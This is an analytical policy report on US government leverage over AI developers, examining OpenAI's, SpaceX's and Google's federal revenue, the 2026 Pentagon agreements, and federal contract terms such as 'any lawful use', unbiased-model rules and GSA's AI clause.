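The leverage test does not really describe the pressure from export restrictions. A developer can turn down a sale and accept the loss, but if it ignores an export restriction, it risks fines and criminal charges, even if it has never sold anything to the government. As Anthropic's revenue rises, federal contracts matter less to it, but an order that takes its best models off the market costs it more.

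An export restriction is a poor way to get a developer to test its models. It can stop people from using a model, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe. To get that information, the government would have to offer to lift the restriction or grant an export license in return for test results. It would then be acting as a regulator, so the amount of AI it bought wouldn't affect its leverage.

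## OpenAI's federal business and its 2026 agreement with the Defense Department

On February 27, 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI agreed to let the Defense Department use its models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI valued the deal at a few million dollars, when its annual revenue was more than $20 billion. A sum that small can hardly explain why OpenAI accepted terms that its closest competitor had just refused.

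### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). It had barely changed in two months and was about 20% below the company's internal target. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the second quarter, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, and *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the quarter.

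Forlini reported that the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it can spend all $130 billion, it could continue at the same rate for almost three years.

But raising more money has become harder. In September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, according to Landymore. By early November it had cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, with about $11 billion committed, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). It was still struggling to fill the round in early December, so $1.25 trillion is closer to an asking price than a settled valuation. OpenAI has also put off selling shares to the public until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

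### Estimating the federal share

OpenAI is privately held and does not publish its federal revenue, but its known federal contracts are a tiny share of its total revenue. The Defense Department's recorded obligations under the 2025 award and U.S. Cyber Command's training agreement total about $5.5 million, or 0.01% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. Counting the award's full ceiling instead, at $100 million a year, raises the share to 0.2%.

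The next table adds generous guesses for the two largest groups of federal users. The February agreement has no separate row because, according to Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff*, it expanded the 2025 award.

| Source of revenue | Yearly amount | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 defense award, as expanded | $100 million | The department spends the full ceiling over two years |
| Cyber Command training | $3.5 million | The command renews its one-year agreement |
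| GenAI.mil | $240 million | OpenAI gets a third of 3 million subscriptions at $20 a month |
| Civilian agencies | $180 million | All 2 million employees use ChatGPT, at $7.50 a month |
| Total | $523.5 million | |

The total is about 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. The true share is probably much lower, but it could be higher because the total leaves out sales through Microsoft's cloud and through contractors. Classified orders could also exceed the award's ceiling, and employees who run agents all day could use far more than the table assumes.

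At OpenAI's gross margin of 33%, $523.5 million in sales would yield about $173 million in gross profit. In the earlier example, delaying a model by two months cost a company 5% of a year's sales. For OpenAI that would be $2.5 billion in sales, or $825 million in gross profit, nearly five times the gross profit it could lose from the federal government under these assumptions.

### What OpenAI accepted and what it kept

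The agreement's central term was the one Anthropic had rejected, but OpenAI said it had kept three limits, which ruled out using its technology for mass surveillance of Americans, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It relied on three kinds of protection to uphold these limits.

The contract itself refers to existing law and policy. The department may not use the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or its own policy requires human control. Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and with several surveillance laws.

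OpenAI also kept technical control of its models, which run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that the company operates and can update. These include classifiers, programs that check users' requests and block those that seem to cross one of the limits. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow.

OpenAI engineers with security clearances would help the department use the models, and OpenAI's safety researchers would also be involved. The company said it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. But Altman said OpenAI would not switch the models off over a lawful military decision it disagreed with, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*. He told staff that operational decisions belonged to Hegseth, Newser reported.

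OpenAI considered these protections stronger than Anthropic's. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, argued that Anthropic had to rely on usage policies because it had already removed some safeguards from the models it gave the military. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought Anthropic had expected too much of contract wording, since a supplier always depends partly on how the department interprets it. Both were answering questions on X (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*).

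Their argument has some merit, because Anthropic could not see what the department did with Claude. But a technical safeguard protects against a use only if OpenAI treats that use as forbidden. If the contract permits a use, blocking it could start the same kind of dispute that Anthropic had.

### The amendment of March 2

Critics quickly found a gap in the surveillance terms. The original contract restricted monitoring of "private information", but agencies can legally buy Americans' location records and browsing histories from data brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that using AI to analyze enough of this data could amount to mass surveillance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*).

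Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman went back to Emil Michael to rework the contract. The new wording bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the ban covers commercially acquired data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services without another contract change. Altman told employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

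Anthropic had reportedly wanted similar guarantees about purchased data, and its insistence on them had been one of the main obstacles in its talks with the department. The department gave them to OpenAI within three days. A Pentagon official told Axios that this proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place" and blamed Anthropic's "personal vendettas". Another explanation is that the department had just driven away one supplier and could not easily do without its replacement. Axios' account gives this some support, since it describes the OpenAI deal as at risk unless the two sides dealt with the surveillance concerns.

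### Criticism of the revised terms

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the amendment a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

The weapons term is weak because it depends on the department's own policy. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the relevant laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. Bullock agreed that the contract seemed to do this for current interpretations of surveillance law. But he saw nothing in the published text that would hold the department to its current weapons policy, which it can rewrite at any time. OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing the full contract, so outsiders can't settle the question.

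The surveillance term forbids "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it may still allow the military to collect data on Americans while targeting foreigners. Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, had raised this problem with the original contract, which cites an executive order that allows such collection. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who works on AI alignment, called the original restrictions "window dressing" on a contract that allowed every lawful use.

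In September a further dispute arose over what OpenAI had agreed to. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that contract papers The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit include a clause requesting a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the clause came from an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers is marked as a draft.

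If OpenAI's account is right, the department asked for a change to the model's behavior and OpenAI refused without losing the contract. If the clause was in the signed version, OpenAI agreed to build a model that refuses the military less often. Either way, the clause covered a government-only version, so it would not have affected ChatGPT's other users. Kahn reported that OpenAI's own safeguards could include extra training to make the models resist requests that crossed the company's limits, which might also have required a special version.

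### Why OpenAI accepted

OpenAI said during the question session on X that the deal was "completely inconsequential" to its revenue and "definitely not worth the cost of a PR blowup". OpenAI was defending itself, but the spending records support its claim about revenue. If the deal brought in $5 million a year, losing about 21,000 subscribers who paid $20 a month would offset it. The protest that sent users to Claude could easily have cost OpenAI more than that. OpenAI may have been counting on larger orders later, but even the generous estimate above is only 1% of its revenue.

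There is better evidence that OpenAI was worried about its standing with the administration. When someone asked Altman whether he was worried that a later dispute over the law might get OpenAI designated a supply chain risk too, he replied, "Yes, I am." He also called a good relationship between the government and AI companies "critical over the next couple of years". Kahn noted that the fight with Anthropic had raised the prospect of the government nationalizing an AI company or forcing one to supply its technology. Avoiding either outcome would be worth far more to OpenAI than any federal contract.

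In a memo, Amodei called Altman "mendacious" and criticized his praise of Trump, according to TechCentral.ie. Amodei runs OpenAI's main competitor and had just lost the department's business, so his opinion is not strong evidence. OpenAI had told the department that designating Anthropic was a mistake, and Altman said so publicly. A company that wanted only to please the administration would probably have kept quiet.

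OpenAI may also have wanted classified work for its own sake. It had held back because it did not think its safeguards were ready, and Altman said it had planned to do only unclassified work until that week, when the department proved "flexible on what we needed." OpenAI had already agreed to expand its 2025 contract with the department in a document signed on February 6, according to Biddle, though that expansion may have covered only unclassified uses.

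The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI wanted to take Anthropic's place. The timing suggests it did. According to Axios, the department began working on an alternative with OpenAI while its talks with Anthropic were failing. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School, complained that AI companies had let the administration "play them off against one another". But Fortune (2026) reported that Altman asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company, and OpenAI also asked the department to settle with Anthropic. These requests are evidence against that motive, although OpenAI risked little by making them if it expected Anthropic to keep refusing.

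OpenAI's leaders also gave reasons of principle. They said the American military needs strong AI models, and Altman said he was "terrified" of AI companies behaving as if they were more powerful than the government. Their own statements are most of the evidence for this motive. OpenAI's staff were divided. Many had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote publicly that he didn't think the deal was worth it.

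Altman most often said he made the deal to calm the conflict between the department and the industry. If that was his goal, the deal didn't achieve it, since Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk within days.

All these motives favored accepting, so the decision alone can't show which mattered most. But the small payment suggests that the department's power over OpenAI came mainly from things other than its budget for AI models. That power was also limited, because OpenAI accepted a broad term on use but kept control of its safety systems, and the published terms didn't require it to change or delay its commercial models.

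### Whether investors make OpenAI more exposed

A company that loses money and is about to sell shares might fear losing a small customer more than the revenue would justify. OpenAI could easily do without the revenue, since at $45 billion a year it uses up $523.5 million in about four days. The greater danger is that investors would take the loss of the customer as a warning about future growth.

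At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI is worth 25 times its annualized revenue. If it permanently lost $523.5 million in yearly sales, its value would fall by about $13 billion at the same multiple. If the dispute also led investors to pay 24 times revenue instead of 25, its value would fall by about another $50 billion. A dispute during fundraising could do more immediate harm. If investors withheld a tenth of a $20 billion round, OpenAI would raise $2 billion less in cash, equal to nearly four years of federal sales on the generous estimate.

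Investors are nervous about OpenAI. When news of its flat revenue came out on December 4, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%, although trouble at the chipmaker Nvidia was also pushing AI stocks down that day. The investors in Landymore's account complained about OpenAI's opaque finances and how fast it spends money, and none of the complaints he reports concerned its government contracts.

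Anthropic's experience also weakens the argument. It went public at a $1.5 trillion valuation while still excluded from defense contracts, and by December 4 its shares were trading 45% above the offering price, Forlini noted. But Anthropic was growing quickly and had a much smaller operating loss than OpenAI. Investors may be less forgiving of a company whose sales have stalled, so OpenAI is probably more exposed than Anthropic was, at least until it has raised the money it needs.

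The same investors would make OpenAI less willing to accept an expensive condition. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that insiders blamed the flat revenue largely on the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. Missing its target by 20% left OpenAI about $12.5 billion a year short, roughly 24 times the generous estimate of its federal sales. If investors punish OpenAI for weak growth, it has more to fear from delaying a good model than from losing the government as a customer. Sharing safety-test results would not slow its growth in the same way, so investor pressure might make OpenAI quicker to agree to that.

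## SpaceX and Google, developers that sell the government more than AI

The government buys little from Anthropic and OpenAI except AI, so those companies stand to lose little more than what agencies spend on their models. xAI and Google belong to larger companies that also sell the government rockets, satellites or cloud computing, and an agency could in principle threaten to stop buying those to get a model changed. SpaceX, xAI's parent, got about a fifth of its 2025 revenue from federal agencies. Alphabet, Google's parent, probably gets less than 1% of its revenue from them.

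### Where SpaceX's federal revenue comes from

SpaceX had $18.7 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). Federal agencies supplied 20.9% of it, or about $3.9 billion, and no other customer supplied more than 10%, as Phillips (2026) reported in *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business*. The federal share fell from 25.2% in 2023 because SpaceX's other revenue grew faster than its federal revenue, which rose by about half over the two years.

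SpaceX's main federal customers are NASA, the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and some intelligence agencies, according to Phillips' *One-Fifth of SpaceX Revenue Comes From Uncle Sam* (2026). SpaceX reports satellite sales to governments and businesses as one figure, so outsiders can only estimate how the $3.9 billion breaks down.

| Source of 2025 revenue | Amount | Likely federal business |
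|---|---|---|
| Rockets and spacecraft | $4.1 billion | Military and intelligence launches, NASA cargo and crew flights |
| Satellite internet for consumers | $7.2 billion | Little or none |
| Satellite services for businesses and governments | $4.2 billion | Military communications and sensing |
| Advertising on X | $1.8 billion | Little or none |
| Other AI revenue | $1.4 billion | Grok for agencies |

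Almost all of the $3.9 billion in federal money must have come from rockets and satellites. xAI's 2025 defense award would be only 2.6% of that total even at its full ceiling of $100 million a year, and civilian agencies were paying $0.42 each for Grok.

The 2025 figures include xAI and the social network X, because SpaceX restated its accounts as if it had owned both all along. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* notes that the federal share would probably be higher without them. Leaving out the $3.2 billion from AI and advertising would raise the share to about 25%. But the merger made xAI, a developer with very little federal revenue, part of a company with a lot of it.

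### The federal share in 2026

SpaceX's revenue reached $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than three times its first-quarter revenue. AI accounted for $7.56 billion, or 52%, of the third-quarter total, up from 17% in 2025, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

Grok accounts for only part of this growth. SpaceX also leases computing power to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. SpaceX (2026) reported $2.56 billion in AI revenue for the second quarter. New computing leases brought in $1.6 billion of that and advertising $367 million, leaving about $600 million for everything else, including subscriptions to Grok and X.

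SpaceX is the only one of the four developers' parent companies that clearly passed the 10% mark in 2025, but it may not stay there. If agencies kept spending at their 2025 rate, about $980 million a quarter, their share of SpaceX's revenue would have been 21% in the first quarter of 2026, 12% in the second and 7% in the third, or about 11% over the nine months.

Federal spending has probably grown, however. In the second quarter, SpaceX's satellite sales to businesses and governments more than doubled from a year earlier, to $1.81 billion. SpaceX also won more than $6 billion in multiyear contracts for Starshield, its satellite network for government customers, mostly through two Space Force awards, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Spread evenly over five years, that $6 billion would add $300 million a quarter, bringing quarterly federal revenue to about $1.28 billion, still a little below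 a tenth of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue.

### Applying the leverage test to SpaceX

If only money mattered, SpaceX should accept conditions that Anthropic and OpenAI would refuse. In the first half of 2026, its rocket and satellite businesses kept about 53% of their revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. At that margin, $3.9 billion in federal sales yields about $2 billion in gross profit a year. Losing those sales might reduce profit by more than that, because SpaceX would still have to pay for satellites already in orbit.

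Delaying a new version of Grok would cost far less. In the earlier example, a two-month delay reduced a company's profit by an amount equal to 2.5% of its yearly revenue. If Grok and the smaller products counted with it bring in $2.4 billion a year, four times their second-quarter revenue, the delay would cost about $60 million. Even if the true cost were ten times that, it would be less than a third of the gross profit on federal sales.

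This is the only case so far in which federal sales alone could pay for a delay. But the calculation assumes that SpaceX would lose all its federal business if it refused, and the government would find it very hard to carry out that threat.

### Whether an agency could threaten SpaceX's launches

The government depends heavily on SpaceX. In 2025 the company launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the National Security Space Launch program, which puts military and intelligence satellites into orbit. It also launched all five American cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station, Washington Technology reported. If the government had canceled SpaceX's launches that year, it would have had to delay most of these missions or find other rockets for them.

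SpaceX depends much less on launching for others. Of its 78 launches in the first half of 2026, 61 carried its own payloads, mainly Starlink satellites. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX told investors that it might put its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts, partly because it wants to build data centers in orbit. If an agency threatened to take its launches elsewhere, SpaceX might therefore be willing to use the rockets itself, although it would lose the agency's payments.

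The two sides came close to testing this in June 2025. President Trump and Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, were quarreling publicly over a spending bill when Trump suggested ending Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would start retiring Dragon, the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but he withdrew the threat within hours. SpaceX's federal revenue still rose about 15% in 2025. The quarrel was unrelated to how xAI trained Grok, but it showed that SpaceX could quickly respond to a threat to its contracts by threatening the space program.

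Contract law gives agencies more freedom to cancel than most private customers have. SpaceX told investors that the government can end contracts "at its convenience and without advance notice", according to Phillips. The contractor normally recovers its costs and a profit on completed work, but not the profit it expected on the rest. An agency can also debar a company from new federal contracts for fraud or other serious misconduct, and extend the ban to its affiliates.

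These powers are poorly suited to a dispute over Grok. Courts rarely overturn a termination for convenience, but a contractor can win by proving that the agency acted in bad faith. Debarment is meant to protect the government from irresponsible contractors, not to punish companies. An agency that canceled a rocket launch over Grok would have trouble explaining how Grok made the rocket less suitable.

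Judge Lin's ruling in the Anthropic case would add to the difficulty. She allowed the government to choose its AI vendor but held it to a stricter standard when its measures went beyond that choice. By that reasoning, an agency would have a strong legal case for putting a training condition in a contract for Grok but a much weaker one for putting it in a contract to launch a satellite, especially if the agency was reacting to Grok's political opinions.

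A threat to withhold future contracts would be easier to carry out. The Space Force can't quickly replace a rocket that is due to launch next month, but it can give more of a planned satellite network to a competitor. A contract worth $6 billion over five years would bring SpaceX about $630 million in gross profit a year at the same margin, roughly ten times the estimated cost of delaying Grok. The Space Force would still have to follow the rules for competitive awards, and SpaceX could protest if it lost for a reason unrelated to the contract.

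SpaceX has so much money at stake that even a threat the government is unlikely to carry out could affect its decision. If SpaceX saw a 3% chance of losing $2 billion in yearly profit, its expected loss would be $60 million, the same as the estimated cost of the delay. But SpaceX may think the chance is lower, because the government would also lose access to space if it followed through. Musk's control of the company makes its response harder to predict. He has enough votes to decide shareholder matters, so he could protect Grok even if other investors wanted to protect the launch contracts.

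### SpaceX's warnings to investors

SpaceX warned that its business could suffer if it failed to maintain good relations with federal agencies. It said those relations "may be affected by which political party controls the presidency" or Congress. It also listed the usual risks of federal work, including budget cuts, audits, lost security clearances and debarment. These warnings show that SpaceX sees political standing as a business risk separate from the quality of its rockets, though they don't indicate how likely such losses are.

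The company also warned that customers might see it as too close to the US government. Some consumers, businesses and foreign governments could then decide not to buy from it. This spillover would be the opposite of the kind Anthropic feared, because SpaceX might win some of these customers by standing up to an agency.

SpaceX's prospectus describes one occasion when a government put pressure on one of Musk's businesses because of another. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country over alleged violations by X. At the time, SpaceX did not own X, and the two were connected only through Musk. SpaceX told investors this could happen again. However, the court's leverage came from its legal power over property in Brazil, not from Brazil being a customer.

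The outside pressure on Grok that SpaceX described also came mainly from regulators. In June 2026 it disclosed investigations in the United States and abroad into allegations that people had used its AI products to create explicit images without consent. SpaceX said such inquiries could lead to penalties and the loss of access to some markets, as had happened before. The Defense Department nevertheless added Grok to GenAI.mil that August. No agency has publicly made a launch contract depend on how SpaceX trains or releases Grok.

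### Google's federal revenue

Google also sells the government more than AI, but its parent, Alphabet, is so large that the extra business barely changes the government's leverage over it. Alphabet had at least $400 billion in revenue in 2025. More than $50 billion of that came from Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI to organizations.

Google's best-known federal contract is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a military cloud contract it has shared with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle since December 2022. The four companies compete for orders worth up to $9 billion in total through mid-2028, and the Pentagon promised none of them a fixed share.

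Google also supplies Gemini to the military through GenAI.mil. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the platform grew from 80,000 daily users at its December launch to 1.5 million by June 2026. That is nearly all of the users the department counted a month later, so "daily" may be used loosely. The next table treats all 1.5 million as daily users, and its other inputs are generous guesses.

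| Source of revenue | Yearly amount | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Shared military cloud contract | $410 million | Google wins a quarter of the $9 billion over five and a half years |
| GenAI.mil | $360 million | The department pays $20 a month for each of 1.5 million users |
| 2025 defense award | $100 million | The department spends the full ceiling over two years |
| Total | $870 million | |

The total is about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue and less than 2% of Google Cloud's. It excludes office software, cloud sales to civilian agencies and most intelligence work. Even if including these tripled the total, it would still be less than 1% of Alphabet's revenue.

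A condition that delayed Google's models would cost the company more than this business is worth. If a delay reduced Google Cloud's profit by 2.5% of its revenue, as in the earlier example, Google would lose at least $1.25 billion. That is more than the whole $870 million, even before subtracting the costs of serving the government. Google also uses Gemini in search and other consumer products, so the full cost of a delay would probably be much higher.

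### Google's changing limits on military work

Google has changed its policy on military uses of AI twice, and its employees influenced the first change more than any federal contract did. In 2018, after thousands of them protested against its work on Project Maven, a program that used AI to analyze drone footage, Google said it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

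Google dropped those two pledges in February 2025, five months before its CDAO award. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They cited global competition for AI leadership and said companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security.

The timing suggests that Google wanted more military work, but it doesn't show that an agency demanded the change. Google won a place on the shared cloud contract in 2022, while the old principles were still in force, so the principles had not kept it out of military business entirely. The federal money Google could then expect was also tiny compared with its other revenue. Competition with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already working with the military, may have mattered more.

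In April 2026, two months after the government cut off Anthropic, Google agreed to let the Defense Department use Gemini for classified work. The agreement covers lawful military uses but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), a Chinese-language article relaying a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo. Google has not published the terms, so it is unclear whether the exclusions are binding limits or only statements of what the two sides intend. If they are not binding, Google gave up more.

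Google has lost some employees over the work. In *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, Collins (2026) reports that one director called the decision to leave over the military contracts "unavoidable". Two researchers' departures from Google DeepMind brought further scrutiny in October, and the BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*. A few resignations cost Alphabet little money, but experienced AI researchers are hard to replace. If many more left, Google could lose more by keeping the military's business than it earned from it.

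The agreements concern what the military may do with Gemini. Google supplies a government version of Gemini on GenAI.mil, so the company can change the settings for military users without changing the commercial product. There is no public evidence that federal work has changed how Google trains Gemini or when it releases new versions.

### Cloud providers as a route to other developers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell agencies other companies' models, so the government could pressure those developers without dealing with them directly. An agency might tell a cloud provider to offer it only models whose developers have shared their safety-test results, which could affect several developers at once.

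The provider may have more federal revenue at stake than the developer. Suppose an agency spends $100 on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft keeps $80 and passes $20 to OpenAI. Microsoft would have a strong reason to relay a reasonable government request to OpenAI. But it can't retrain OpenAI's models, so it can only add its own filters, stop offering the models to agencies, or ask OpenAI to change them. Filters would produce another government-only version. If Microsoft stopped offering the models to agencies, OpenAI would lose only federal sales, a small part of its business.

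The pressure would be much greater if a provider stopped selling a developer's models to everyone or refused to rent the developer computing power, but the provider would have little financial reason to do either. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, over 50 times the ceiling of the shared military cloud contract. Several providers will split that money over several years, but four companies also share the military contract.

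SpaceX's dealings with Anthropic show how weak this route can be. One unnamed customer supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue, and the details point to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That share of SpaceX's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 would be about $1.5 billion, an annual rate of $6.1 billion. If the customer is Anthropic, it was paying SpaceX at a higher rate than the federal government did in 2025.

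SpaceX's computing leases began to bring in large sums within months of Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. A court had blocked the order by then, but Claude was still excluded from Defense Department contracts. SpaceX, one of the military's most important suppliers, was evidently willing to do business with Anthropic despite that exclusion.

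## Terms the government has attached to AI purchases

Federal agencies attach four main conditions when they buy AI. Developers have met them by signing different contracts with the government or by building separate versions for it. There is no public evidence that any developer retrained or delayed a commercial model to comply.

| Condition | Who issued it | What it requires | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
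| "Any lawful use" term | Defense secretary, January 2026 | Letting the department use a model for every legal purpose | Contracts |
| Rules on "unbiased" models | White House budget office, December 2025 | Documents about the model, and correction of biased answers | Contracts, and possibly settings for federal users |
| AI contract clause | GSA, September 2026 | Data protection, reasonable efforts at accuracy, government tests | Contracts, and probably data handling for federal users |
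| Security authorization | GSA and the Defense Department | Meeting federal standards for cloud services | The product for federal users |

### The "any lawful use" term

In an AI strategy issued on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave his department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. Developers' usage policies normally forbid some legal uses, but the new term lets the department use the models for anything the law permits.

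To accept the term, a developer only has to sign it, with no engineering work. How much accepting it hurts the developer depends on how customers and employees react. Anthropic refused and lost most of its defense work. OpenAI accepted the term but negotiated its own limits. By May 1, two months before Hegseth's July 8 deadline, eight companies had agreed to a similar term for classified networks.

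Another of Hegseth's demands could have affected training. He barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, as Defense One (2026) reported, and ordered benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. A critic quoted in the R Street piece called that deadline unrealistic for "such a fundamentally difficult challenge". People disagree about what counts as an objective answer to a political question, so a developer can't easily know whether its model would pass. If it failed, the developer could probably satisfy the department by changing the model's instructions for military users.

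President Trump went further in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant waivers of up to a year for suppliers they need. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* says officials seemed determined to prevent another dispute like Anthropic's. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the principles to become contract requirements, so they were not yet binding in June.

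If they do become terms, they could weaken the protections OpenAI negotiated, because the company might need approval for every important update to its safety filters. The memorandum also ordered the Defense Department to revise its policy on autonomous weapons by early September. OpenAI's limit partly depends on that policy.

### The rules on "unbiased" models

An executive order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two principles for the language models that agencies buy. The models should answer factual questions truthfully and should not favor an ideology. In December 2025, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply these principles (Vought 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). Every new order for a language model must now include contract terms on the principles. Agencies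 had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance to its own buyers in May.

To meet the minimum requirement, developers mostly provide paperwork they already have. An agency must ask for the usage policy, a model card or similar document, user guides and a way to report biased answers. A model card often summarizes the model's training, identified risks and test scores. For some uses, the agency may also want details of training methods, content filters and bias tests. Vought told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

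Sending an agency existing documents might take a few thousand dollars of staff time, while a developer that refuses could lose the sale. An agency can also terminate a contract for default if the vendor won't correct a model that violates the principles. By the leverage test, even a small federal customer can obtain a condition that costs so little to meet.

Correcting a biased model could cost more, though the developer may not have to retrain it. Vought's list of useful controls includes instructions that an agency can add to the developer's own, which would change the model's answers only for that agency. The neutrality principle also exempts ideological judgments that a user asks for or can readily see.

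Agencies may choose to ask vendors what changes they made to comply with regulations from governments other than the US federal government, which would include state and European AI laws. Vendors would only have to disclose the changes, but they might worry about how an agency would react to safety work they have done for other governments.

The rules don't apply to national security systems, and they expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. They are harder to enforce when an agency buys through a reseller. Vought acknowledged that what the agency learns will then depend on "the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate".

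### GSA's contract clause

GSA tried to put its own version of the "any lawful use" term into contracts, then withdrew it. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), would have given agencies a license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies, but would not have required the vendor to retrain the model or change its weights.

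Suppliers criticized the license and the treatment of open-source software, and GSA delayed the clause and substantially rewrote it, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). GSA published the new draft on June 17 and took comments until August 3 (GSA 2026, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*). The new draft dropped the sweeping license (Crowell & Moring 2026, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*) and the ban on refusals based on vendor policy (Wiley, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*).

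The law firm PilieroMazza found that the revised draft of the GSA's AI clause covered fewer contractors but imposed far more detailed and enforceable obligations on those it did cover. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, including to the terms on unbiased AI and open-source models (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

GSA issued the final AI contract clause in late September, effective October 19. It planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6 and begin formal rulemaking later, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause overrides a contractor's usage policy or terms of service where they conflict with it.

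The final text includes several terms on how a model behaves, as reported by Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*:

- The contractor must make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to give accurate answers and admit uncertainty.
- The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses.
- The contractor must report material changes that weaken safety guardrails, increase bias or make answers less truthful within seven days.
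- The government may suspend its use of the model at any time.

If an agency ends an order because the contractor failed to comply, the contractor may have to pay for removing the system. GSA capped that payment at 25% of the order's value.

The clause mentions training, but developers already want their models to give commercial customers accurate answers, so "reasonable efforts" probably requires little that they would not do anyway. If ChatGPT or Claude became more accurate next year, it would be very hard to tell how much the clause had contributed.

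The clause may not bind the developer if a cloud provider runs the model and the developer never receives the agency's prompts. The company that signs the contract is often a reseller, and it has to pass the terms on only to suppliers that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That makes sense for data protection, but a safety condition with the same limit could fail to bind the company that trains the model.

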